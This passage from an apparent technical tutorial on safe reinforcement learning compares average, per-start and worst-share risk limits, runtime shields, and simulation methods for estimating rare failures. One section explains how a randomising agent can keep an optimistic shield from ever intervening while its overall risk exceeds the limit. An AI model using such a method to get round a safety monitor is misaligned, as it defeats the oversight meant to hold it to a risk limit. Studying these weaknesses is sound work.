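The figures never fall from one row to the next, so a worst-share limit is at least as strict as the average limit and no stricter than the limit on every start. An average limit can leave a rare start almost unprotected. A start with probability μ(s) adds μ(s)ρ(s) to the average, so under an average limit ω its risk can be as high as ω/μ(s). With ω = 0.10, a start that occurs in 5% of episodes could be fatal every time and add only 0.05 to the average, half the limit.

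The worst-half figure is also useful to an operator who doubts the log, because it is the highest average risk possible if no start is more than twice as common as in the log. Wet starts would then make up at most 40% of the total, and 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.4 is again 0.104. In general, the average over the worst share α of starts is the highest average risk possible if no start is more than 1/α times as common as in the log (a density ratio of at most 1/α).

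Financial analysts do the same calculation with losses and call it *conditional value-at-risk*. Here it has to use the risk of each start, because using the outcomes of episodes would add no information to the average. Every episode either ends in a fall or doesn't, so the worst 10% of policy 1's episodes are the 7.2% with a fall and another 2.8% without one, however the falls are spread over the starts.

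### How the limit changes the best policy

The choice of limit also affects which policy is best. Suppose an episode starts in A or B with equal probability and lasts one step. In either state, a risky action has an expected reward of 10 and is fatal with probability 0.1. A safe action has no risk, but it earns only 8 in A and 5 in B. The limit is 0.05.

If the policy takes the risky action with probability a in A and b in B, then

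average value = 0.5 × (8 + 2a) + 0.5 × (5 + 5b) = 6.5 + a + 2.5b

average risk = 0.05a + 0.05b

An average limit of 0.05 therefore requires a + b to be at most 1. The same amount of risk adds more value in B than in A, so the best policy always takes the risky action in B and never in A. Its value is 9, and its risk from B is 0.1, twice the limit. If the limit applies to each starting state separately, neither a nor b can exceed 0.5. The best policy then takes each action with probability 0.5 in both states and has a value of 8.25.

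Now suppose that 90% of episodes start in A and 10% in B. The table compares the results and includes one worst-share limit for the case of equal weights.

| Weights of A and B | Limit of 0.05 applies to | Risky action in A | Risky action in B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | the average | never | always | 9.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | the worst three quarters | never | 3/4 of the time | 8.38 |
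| 0.5 and 0.5 | every start | half the time | half the time | 8.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | the average | 4/9 of the time | always | 9.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | every start | half the time | half the time | 8.85 |

Under the average limit, the agent now takes a risk in A that it used to avoid, even though A itself hasn't changed. This happens because B has become rare. Taking the risky action in B now adds only 0.01 to the average risk. That leaves 0.04 for A, so the agent can take the risky action there with probability 4/9 (0.9 × 0.1 × 4/9 = 0.04). If the limit applies to each starting state separately, the best policy in this example is the same for both sets of weights.

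The fractions in the table come from randomising between actions. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) that, for problems with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors for value and risk, some best policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. A limit on the average risk is one constraint, and the extra "start" state used to calculate averages turns any starting distribution into a fixed starting state, so the agent randomises in no state other than A. Limiting the risk from every starting state imposes two constraints here, and the agent randomises in both states.

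An operator who insists on a deterministic policy loses some value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an average limit, the best deterministic policy takes the risk only in B and is worth 8.2 instead of 9. The loss may usually be smaller. In Geibel's experiments on randomly generated MDPs, the best policies rarely randomised, and a method restricted to deterministic policies did about as well. He adds that one can construct problems where the restricted method does worse.

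### Arguments for each limit

The average limit allows the highest value for a given number of catastrophes. With equal weights, the policy worth 9 and the policy worth 8.25 are both fatal in 5 episodes out of 100, so the limit on every start lowers the value by 0.75 without preventing a single death. The operator could also get the value of 8.25 with an average risk of 0.035 instead of 0.05, by taking the risky action in B 70% of the time and never in A.

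This argument is convincing if the same people face both starts, or if nobody knows in advance which start they will face. It is weaker if different people face A and B. The people in B then bear all the risk, and the safety of the people in A doesn't help them. A limit on the risk from every start gives both groups the same protection.

Another advantage of a limit on every start is that it doesn't depend on the starting distribution. If the share of wet starts rises from 20% to 90%, policy 2 still has a risk of at most 0.10, and nobody has to update a log to know this. (Someone still has to list the starts. An icy loading dock that nobody thought of is as much of a problem as before.)

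In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki want an even stricter requirement for autonomous driving and similar systems. They limit the probability of a hazard in every state, including those where no episode can start. They also require a single policy that is best in every state, and it must be deterministic so that it is easier to explain.

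The main objection to limiting the risk from every starting state is that it ignores how rare a state is. Suppose one episode in a million starts on the ramp, where the robot has a risk of 0.5 under any policy. No policy can then meet a limit of 0.10 from every start, although the ramp adds only 0.0000005 to the average risk. Lee and colleagues want the agent to take the least dangerous action wherever no action is safe enough. This is sensible, but it leaves the operator without a guarantee for those states.

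A worst-share limit handles the ramp better, because a start with a probability of one in a million can add at most 0.00001 to the mean over the worst 10% of episodes. But the limit protects large groups of starts, not individual ones. It also requires a starting distribution and a choice of share, and there is often no natural choice. With a limit of 0.10, policy 1 fails if the share is below about 53% and passes if it is above.

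A limit on the risk from every starting state can still hide an average if the operator's model treats different situations as the same state. In the building where one robot in five has worn tyres, the risk from wet floor under policy 1 is 0.130 with good tyres and 0.512 with worn ones, or 0.206 on average. If the model has a single state called "wet floor", policy 1 meets a limit of 0.25 from every start, even though robots with worn tyres fall more than half the time when they start on wet floor.

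### Repeated episodes

An average risk also doesn't determine what happens over many episodes. Suppose each robot runs 20 episodes under policy 1. If its starting floor is drawn afresh each time, the probability that it falls at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.072)²⁰ ≈ 0.78

But perhaps the building has wet and dry areas and each robot always starts in the same one. If 80% of the robots belong to the dry area, the probability for a randomly chosen robot is

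0.8 × (1 − 0.96²⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.80²⁰) ≈ 0.64

The average risk in the first episode is 0.072 in both cases. The second probability, 0.64, is lower because the falls are concentrated on fewer robots, and a robot that would have fallen five times counts only once. Within 20 episodes, 99% of the robots that start on a wet floor fall, compared with 56% of the others.

The difference is large enough to change which policy looks better.

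| Starting floor | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| drawn afresh for each episode | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| the same for all 20 episodes | 0.64 | 0.69 |

If a fall destroys the robot and the floors are fixed, nearly all the robots in the wet area are destroyed within 20 episodes under policy 1. In the dry area, which has many more robots, 56% are destroyed under policy 1 and 64% under policy 2. Policy 1 is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants as many robots as possible left after 20 episodes. If the operator repairs fallen robots and worries about the people they fall on, the number of falls matters more. The expected number of falls per robot is 20 × 0.072 = 1.44 under policy 1 and 1.20 under policy 2, whether or not the floors are fixed.

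Fixed floors can also make a fleet appear to improve. If the operator doesn't replace robots that fall, the wet area loses its robots faster than the dry one. By the sixth episode, only about 9% of the surviving robots are in the wet area, and the fall rate under policy 1 has dropped from 0.072 to about 0.055. The controller is no safer, and replacing the lost robots would bring back the old rate.

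### Judging the risk again on the way

The average risk is the risk of an episode before anyone knows the starting floor. Limiting the risk from each starting floor means assessing the same episode once that floor is known. One could also reassess the risk after every step.

The risk equation implies that the risk stays the same on average during an episode, but it rises in some episodes and falls in others until it ends at 0 or 1. A robot that starts on dry floor under policy 1 has a risk of 0.04. After one step, it is on wet floor with probability 0.20 and has a risk of 0.20. Otherwise, it has delivered its parcel and has no risk left. In general, an episode that starts with risk ρ reaches a state with a risk of r or more with probability at most ρ/r. For r = 0.20, this bound is 0.04/0.20 = 0.20, which equals the actual probability in this example.

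If there is any risk, no risk limit below 1 can hold until the end of every episode. Someone therefore has to choose which states the limit applies to, and Geibel and Wysotzki leave that choice to the user. The limit covers every non-terminal state in their small grid world, but only the initial state in the tank problem.

Limiting the risk from each of several starting states makes it harder to find a good policy, because the right action may depend on where the episode began. Suppose the limit is 0.10 from each of two starts, and both lead to the same corridor. From one start the agent has a risk of 0.08 before it reaches the corridor, and from the other it has none. The corridor has a shortcut with a risk of 0.05. An agent from the safe start can take the shortcut, but for the other agent the total risk would be 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.126, which is over the limit. A stationary policy has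 to treat both agents alike once they are in the corridor. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that there may be no stationary deterministic policy that is best from every start.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how repeatedly reassessing risk can cause problems for a learning agent. The agent can try to move left into a fatal state or right to a second state. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first state. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the risk limit is 0.85. Always going right has a risk of 0.59. Always going left has a better value because its episodes are shorter, but its risk of 0.89 exceeds the limit.

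An agent that currently goes right calculates that a single left move, followed by right moves, would have a risk of 0.82. This is within the limit, so it switches to going left. But it now also goes left every time it comes back, which raises the risk to 0.89, so it switches back. Then a single left move looks acceptable again, and the agent never settles on either policy. Lee and colleagues solve this by having the agent remember past tests. An action that has broken the limit once stays forbidden, and the agent settles on going right. But early risk estimates can be badly wrong, which could forbid an action permanently. Their full method therefore starts with the risk within one step, which doesn't depend on the policy, and extends the horizon one step at a time.

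### Keeping to a limit while the agent runs

A *shield* is a program that watches an agent and replaces actions it classifies as too dangerous. Since it acts at every step, it has to translate a limit on the risk measured from the start into decisions about individual actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible.

In one of their examples, the agent takes three steps. In each of the first two, it can choose a careful action with no risk or a shortcut that is fatal with probability 0.1. The last step is fatal with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does, so the lowest possible total risk is 0.1. The limit on total risk is 0.2. Taking one shortcut raises the total to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271. A shield that checked each shortcut separately, assuming the agent is otherwise careful, would calculate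 a risk of 0.19 both times and allow both.

To prevent this, Heck and colleagues keep a running total that they call *incurred risk*. For each choice so far, they take the amount by which it raised the lowest risk still achievable, and multiply it by the probability of getting to that choice:

incurred risk = Σ_k P(h_k) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before choice k)

Here h_k is the history up to choice k. The allowance is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, or 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which uses 0.09 of the allowance. The agent reaches the second choice with probability 0.9, so another shortcut would use 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 more. The total would be 0.171, which exceeds the allowance of 0.1, so the shield blocks the second shortcut.

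An agent that randomises can still get past this shield. Suppose it flips a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut. Heck and colleagues calculate that this uses 0.045 of the allowance. If the agent then always takes the second shortcut, its incurred risk is 0.0855 in the episodes where it took the first one and 0.09 in the others. Both are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, above the limit. In each episode, the shield counts only the second shortcut taken in that episode and misses the one the agent would have taken if the coin had landed the other way.

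Heck and colleagues call this shield *optimistic* because it assumes the best about everything not yet observed. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst. It doesn't even allow the coin toss, since the agent might take every shortcut afterwards. This keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments the pessimistic shield allowed little more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

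No shield can avoid this dilemma completely. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a small MDP in which no shield can hold every agent to the limit without interfering with some agent that already meets it. With a limit of 0.5, the agent first moves to one of two states with equal probability. Both states offer a harmless action and one that is certainly fatal. An agent meets the limit if it chooses the fatal action in only one of the states, but not if it chooses it in both. When the agent chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other state.

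If we replace the random move with a random start, the limit in this example becomes a limit on the average risk over two starts. The shield would then have to divide the allowed risk between the starts in advance, for instance by letting the agent choose the fatal action with probability at most p from one start and at most 1 − p from the other. Any p would keep the average within 0.5 but would also block some acceptable agents. A separate limit on each start avoids this division, although the same problem can still arise within an episode.

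The best shields in the paper divide the allowance according to what the agent tries to do. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add choices from the agent's log one at a time, keeping each only if the riskiest agent they would let through is still within the limit. A shield that learns while it runs must wait until an episode ends before adding anything. Otherwise it could allow the fatal action in whichever of the two states the agent reached, and the agent would end up choosing it in both.

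On a simulated drone delivery task, one agent had a risk of 0.240 without a shield. With a limit of 0.05, a shield that permitted only the safest actions brought the risk to 0 but allowed just 21% of the agent's choices. A shield built from a log allowed 26% with a risk of 0.050, and it allowed 66% when the limit was 0.2. On a power-management task, Heck and colleagues also tried a shield that blocks actions based only on how much each one raises the risk at that step. With a limit of 0.01, this shield blocked none of the actions of an agent with a risk of 0.479.

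### How much starts differ in practice

The robot has only two starts, and their risks under policy 1 differ by a factor of five. Risk can also vary widely between starts when neural networks are used on larger problems. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, studied a benchmark called Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid map to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the car can change its speed by one unit in each direction, but with probability 0.2 the road is slippery and the change fails. They trained small neural networks to drive and used simulated runs to estimate the probability of a crash when the car starts at rest in each cell of the map.

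On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most starting cells. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the map. It generally rose with distance from the goal, but even on the smallest map it was relatively high in the left turn just before the goal. A single average for each map would not show how the crash probability varied with the starting cell.

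More training can make a policy worse from some starting states while its average improves. On one map, Gros and colleagues compared a network after 70,000 training episodes with the same network after 90,000. The average return and the overall probability of reaching the goal had both risen slightly, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start of the track had dropped below 0.25. The learning curve, which engineers normally use to decide when to stop training, did not show this drop.

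The starting states used in training matter too. On a ring-shaped map, a car can reach the goal by a top or a bottom route. One network, trained only from the starting line, happened to find the bottom route first and never learned to drive on the top part of the map. Another network, trained from random points, did not have this gap. If the car always begins at the starting line, the gap may do no harm, and an average over real starts would rightly give it little weight. The gap becomes a serious problem if someone later starts the car elsewhere.

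These maps describe cars that start at rest. A car that began at the starting line would pass through most cells at speed, so its risk there could be quite different. The maps therefore don't show how the risk changes during a run.

The policy is also not always the cause of a high risk from a given start. In a stress test, Gros and colleagues raised the probability that a speed change fails from 0.2 to 0.5, and used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each cell. Even the best possible policy could no longer be sure of reaching the goal. The network matched the best possible result only near the goal line and did clearly worse elsewhere. An operator who wants to limit the risk from every start needs this comparison, because retraining can't make a start safe if it is dangerous for every policy.

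Checking every starting state separately takes a lot of computation. In a study of larger versions of one map, with up to almost 150 million states, Gros and colleagues used about 158,000 hours of processing time. The checks are independent, so many computers can share the work.

Gros and colleagues suggest starting additional training runs in the weak regions that such maps reveal. A training method based on this idea pauses at regular intervals, tests the policy from representative states in each region, and gives priority to the regions where the policy did badly. On Racetrack, this made the policies significantly better in critical situations. How well the method works depends on which states are chosen to represent each region, because a region can look good if those states happen to be its easy ones.

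Another approach is to restrict the starting states instead of improving the policy. An engineer works out a set of states from which the controller should always succeed, and starts the system only from that set. The calculation usually relies on a simplified model, so the set may include some states from which the real system fails. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, check such a set by running a more detailed simulation from many starting states. They then certify, with a stated level of confidence, that the probability of failure is below some number.

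In one test, a car with adaptive cruise control has to brake behind another car. The set of safe starts was based on the assumption that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the detailed simulation it managed only 3. The probability of a collision, averaged over the set with all starts equally likely, was 0.00845. In this simulation a given start either leads to a collision or it doesn't, so the car always crashes from about 0.8% of the starts and never from the rest. The mean risk over the worst 1% of starts is 0.845.

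The starts that lead to a crash all lie in a small region near the edge of the set. One use that Dietrich and colleagues have in mind is to let a controller do whatever is most comfortable for the passengers as long as the car stays inside the set. If comfort means braking late, the controller will often bring the car close to the edge. The crash rate could then be much higher than 0.00845, and removing the region near the edge from the set would be safer than relying on the average.

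In their other test, a small four-rotor aircraft has to stay between two heights, and its failures cluster at low altitudes near the edge of the region they identified. From a million simulated flights, their method showed a failure probability of no more than 0.0138, and a standard method showed no more than 0.0143. An estimate from 100 million flights was about 0.0137. Both bounds are very close to the average, but an even tighter bound would give no more information about the low-altitude starts.

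## Estimating risk by simulation when failures are rare

The delivery robot's model is small enough to solve exactly. For a neural network that drives a car or balances a humanoid robot, simulation is often the only way to estimate average risk and value. One draws a starting state from μ, runs the policy until the episode ends, and records the return and whether the episode reached a fatal state. After n episodes, the fraction of failures estimates the average risk, and the mean return estimates the average value. Statisticians call these *Monte Carlo* estimates. The method works for anything one can simulate, but it takes very many episodes when failures are rare.

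### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 episodes of policy 1 and counts 72 falls. The estimated risk r is 0.072, and its standard error is

√(r(1 − r)/n) = √(0.072 × 0.928/1,000) ≈ 0.0082

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 0.056 to 0.088.

This formula breaks down when there are few failures. If there are none, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the policy were certainly safe. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* avoids this by including every risk that the observed count does not rule out. If the true risk is p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p for which this probability is 5%:

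(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that a policy's risk is below 0.0001, the operator needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the upper limit on the risk is about 4.7/n after n episodes, so the operator needs about 47,000 episodes.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that believes the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth putting on the road only if it has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without an accident.

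Measuring a small risk takes even more episodes than showing that it is below a limit. If the risk is p and we run n episodes, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about a million episodes if the risk is 0.0001.

All these intervals account only for sampling error. As He and colleagues warn, a simulator that differs from the real system can understate the risk, and running more episodes in it doesn't correct the error. A wrong starting distribution can cause the same problem.

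### Why the value needs fewer episodes

The return of policy 1 has a mean of 8.44 and a standard deviation of about 2.7. Ten episodes are enough to estimate the average value with a relative error of 10%, but estimating the average risk with the same relative error takes about 1,300. The risk takes more episodes because only about one in fourteen contains a fall, while every episode adds information about the typical return.

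This advantage disappears if the return includes a huge penalty for failure. In the car example, a one-mile trip usually earns one unit but loses 100 million units if it ends in an accident. At one accident per 100 million trips, the accidents cancel out everything the other trips earn, but a test of a million trips would probably contain no accidents, so the mean return would look excellent. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the range of possible returns, the required number of trips grows with the square of that range, which for the car is a factor of 10¹⁶. The actual variance is much smaller than the worst case this bound allows for, but it is still about 10⁸.

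### Episodes that stop early

Simulations usually have a time limit, and the tester has to decide how to count the episodes that are still going when it runs out. Suppose the tester stops every episode of policy 1 after one step. By then, 3.6% of episodes have ended in a fall and 26% are unfinished. Counting the unfinished ones as safe gives a risk of 0.036, half the true figure, and leaving them out gives 0.049, which is also too low. Counting them all as falls gives 0.296. As in interval iteration, the true risk lies between the lowest and highest estimates, and allowing more steps brings those two closer together.

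Stopping episodes early also biases the estimate of value. The mean return after one step is 6.44 instead of 8.44, because the unfinished episodes include the penalty for a step but no reward yet. In a task where penalties come late, the estimate would be too high instead.

Some applications need the risk over a fixed period. In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability of a collision within 10 to 20 seconds, so that a car can hand control back to its driver in time. Like Geibel and Wysotzki, they write this risk as an expected sum. They simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each and found that driver traits such as aggressiveness were more useful for predicting rear-end collisions the further ahead they looked. Stopping a test too early can therefore also lead to misjudging which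 starting states are dangerous.

### Variance within and between starts

An episode's outcome depends partly on where it starts and partly on what happens afterwards. The variance of the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, splits accordingly:

ρ(μ)(1 − ρ(μ)) = Σ_s μ(s) ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s)) + Σ_s μ(s)(ρ(s) − ρ(μ))²

The first sum is the variance within starts and the second is the variance between them. For policy 1 with 80% dry starts, the total variance is 0.0668, of which 0.0627 is within starts and 0.0041 is between them.

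*Stratified sampling* removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between starts. The tester runs exactly 800 episodes from dry floor and 200 from wet floor, instead of drawing each start at random, and weights the two failure rates by μ. This gives the same precision with 6% fewer episodes. The tester can also make the number of episodes from each start proportional to μ(s)√(ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s))), which shifts episodes toward starts where the outcome is less certain. About 34% of episodes then start on wet floor, and the reduction rises to 16%.

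These savings are small because the starting floor is a weak predictor of whether the robot will fall. Even when it starts on wet floor, it stays upright in four episodes out of five. But in the braking simulation of Dietrich and colleagues, each start either always leads to a collision or never does. All the variance is therefore between starts, and a tester who knows roughly which starts lead to collisions can save far more.

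### Importance sampling over starts

With *importance sampling*, the tester draws starts from a different distribution q and corrects for it with the weights from the section on starting distributions. If episode i starts in s_i, and c_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i c_i × μ(s_i)/q(s_i)

Its expected value is the average risk for any q that includes every start with a positive risk. Only the variance depends on q, so the best q is the one that minimises the expected square of a single term. Since c² = c, this is

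Σ_s q(s) × (μ(s)/q(s))² × ρ(s) = Σ_s μ(s)² ρ(s)/q(s)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the q(s) add up to 1, gives

(Σ_s μ(s)√ρ(s))² ≤ Σ_s μ(s)² ρ(s)/q(s)

The two sides are equal exactly when q(s) is proportional to μ(s)√ρ(s), so the best sampling density is proportional to the original density times the square root of the failure probability.

It is easy to leave out the square root by mistake and sample in proportion to μ(s)ρ(s), so that each start's share of episodes matches its share of failures. If every start carries some risk, substituting this q into the sum gives ρ(μ), the same figure as for plain simulation. For policy 1, this choice puts 56% of episodes on wet floor and saves nothing, while the best choice puts 36% there and saves 15%.

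The savings are much larger when the danger is concentrated in a few starts. Suppose a robot in another building starts 1% of its episodes on a loading dock, where its risk is 1 in 100. Everywhere else its risk is 1 in a million. The average risk is about 0.0001, and measuring it with a 10% error takes about 990,000 episodes of plain simulation. With the best q, half of the episodes start on the dock, and about 39,000 episodes in total are enough.

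The catch is that the best q depends on the risk of each start, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

### Learning where an agent fails from its weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this problem in 2018 by training a neural network to predict the probability of failure from each starting state. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average because the weights correct for whatever q the tester uses.

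A failure predictor needs failures to learn from, and a trained agent may produce very few. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing, and it failed about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000. A predictor that learned only from the finished agent would need many times that number. But agents fail often while they are still learning, and the training process records these failures anyway. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, and gave it as inputs how far along in training each version was and how much random noise its actions contained.

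They give a simplified argument for why this should work. Suppose the failure probability is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the start and the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples from which to learn the difficulty of the starts. The predictor may still be badly wrong about the final agent's weakness, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same constant, so it doesn't change q.

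The tester draws a start s at random from μ and keeps it with probability √f(s), where f is the prediction. Drawing starts and running the predictor take almost no time compared with running an episode, so it doesn't matter that the tester discards most of the starts.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a car in a racing simulator drives around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, the humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median for five agents) and to estimate the risk to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

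| Task | Aim | Random starts | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | estimate the risk | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | estimate the risk | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time, or 76 minutes including training the predictor, instead of 77 hours. A simpler method, which reruns the starts where the agent failed during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents because that agent had learned to handle those starts, though it still failed from others.

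The savings for estimating the risk are smaller, at factors of 14 and 34. This is because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing in the right proportions, while a tester who wants just one failure can concentrate on the worst starts. To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew up to 10,000 starts at a time and ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. To check their risk estimates, they ran 5 million plain episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, which gave the true risks to within about 5% and 20%, respectively.

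A test of 300,000 episodes, as many as in the humanoid's whole training, would have about a 7% chance of containing no failure. With 30,000 episodes, the chance is 76%, and a tester would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

This also makes it hard to pick the best of several agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of plain simulation, 36 of them had never failed, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester could pick a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen by plain simulation. The last version would have been a poor choice, since reliability went up and down during training.

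### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

The method assumes that weak agents and the final agent fail in related ways. This need not be true. Training might remove every failure the early versions had and introduce a new one, such as a habit that saves energy but is unsafe in one rare pose.

In the building with the loading dock, suppose another 1% of episodes start in a lift, where the robot's risk is also 0.01. The predictor rates the dock as risky but gives the lift a risk of one in a million, the same as everywhere else. The true average risk is 0.0002. In a test of 2,000 episodes, about 1,000 start on the dock and only 10 in the lift. About nine in ten such tests contain no failure in the lift and give estimates near 0.0001, half the true risk. In the tenth, a single failure in the lift is weighted so heavily that it raises the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the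 true risk. The estimates are correct on average, but most testers get one that is too low and see nothing in their results to suggest it.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and mention several things that reduce it. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, which wastes some episodes but rarely makes the tester miss a failure. On the humanoid, they used a predictor that gives higher probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. The tester can also run plain simulation alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and rely on it if it finds several failures. They point out that plain simulation with the same number of episodes would usually find no failures. In the example, 2,000 plain episodes would contain 0.4 failures on average.

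Another precaution is to set a minimum for q. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a learned risk score to choose scenarios for walking robots and robot arms. They pick a fraction ε of the scenarios without regard to the score, so every candidate has some chance of being chosen. If all candidates are equally common, no weight can then exceed 1/ε. This limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make that failure any likelier to appear than in a plain simulation with ε times as many episodes. For evaluation, they use the weights unchanged, which is exact on average. For training, they rescale the weights within a limited set of collected scenarios, which is only approximately right and cannot account for scenarios that were never selected.

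Importance sampling also helps little when failures aren't rare. For example, Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a small aircraft that failed in about 1.4% of flights, and it barely lowered the upper bound.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier stages

In *splitting*, the tester breaks the path to failure into stages, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies the probabilities. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which starting states are dangerous.

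Under policy 1, the robot has to be on wet floor before it can fall. If 80% of episodes start on dry floor, the probability that an episode ever includes wet floor is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Once the robot is on wet floor, the probability of a fall is 0.20, so the average risk is 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072. A tester can estimate the 0.36 from one batch of episodes, stopping each as soon as the robot reaches wet floor, and the 0.20 from another batch that starts on wet floor.

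With only two stages and a fairly common failure, this hardly saves anything. For rarer failures, the tester needs a score that shows how close the system has come to failing, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run 1,000 episodes and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach.
3. Start new episodes from the states in which those 100 crossed the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
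4. Repeat with a higher threshold each time until the next threshold would be failure itself.
5. Multiply the fractions that passed each stage.

Estimating a risk of 0.0001 takes four stages if each has a probability of 0.1. With roughly 4,000 independent episodes in total, the relative error would be about 19%. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 episodes for the same precision. In practice the error is larger, because episodes that continue from the same state resemble each other. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that the estimate can be substantially wrong if there are too few episodes in each stage.

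The product formula is standard in both physics and engineering. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) applies it to the probability that a system reaches one end state before falling back to another. Variants differ in how they handle the copies. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), Fixed Effort starts each stage from the runs that reached the next level, while RESTART splits runs as they rise and merges them when they drop below a level.

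*Subset simulation* applies the same idea to an episode's inputs, such as its starting state, rather than to the states along the way. The tester makes small random changes to the inputs that scored highest and keeps a change only if the new episode still passes the threshold. This is useful if the simulator cannot restart from the middle of an episode.

### The choice of score

The ideal score for a state is its risk, but the simulation is needed to estimate that risk, so testers use a substitute, such as the distance to an obstacle. In a test problem in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025), five quantities start at 1, and the system fails if any of them drops below 0. The intermediate thresholds are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

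A poor substitute score can make the estimate miss failures. Suppose a robot can either slide slowly towards a staircase or tip over without warning, and the score is its distance from the stairs. Nearly all the episodes that survive the first stage are slides, so the estimate will usually leave out most of the tipping. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a case where the danger is that an alarm breaks after the inspection that would have found the fault but before the emergency. A score that ignores time gives a broken alarm the same value the day before an inspection as the day after.

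The final threshold also must not exclude any failures. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which covers a method that sets its thresholds as it goes, requires every state in the rare set to score at or above the final threshold. Some harmless states may reach it too, but the variance increases with their number.

Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation because their only signal was whether the agent had failed. Every safe episode therefore had the same score, and they could not select a top 10% to continue from.

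*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples instead. It uses a neural network to convert each input into a list of numbers, then scores the input by how close those numbers are to those of known failures. One test measured how often small random changes to images of handwritten digits cause a classifier to make mistakes. Sampling a million changes per image gave an average reference probability of 0.0040. Estimates using the learned scores matched this reference with a mean error of 0.000011 to 0.000015, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.0096, more than twice the reference. But a failure with probability 0.004 is not very rare, which is also why a good reference was available.

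Wang and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, assuming no stage overestimates on average. This guarantee holds even if the tester stops at an early stage, but it rules out only extreme overestimates. It doesn't limit underestimates, which are a bigger worry for an operator who wants to know whether a policy is safe enough.

### Rare behaviour in language models

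For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and the rest of the variation comes from the randomness in generating the response. Recent methods differ in whether they sample prompts or responses.

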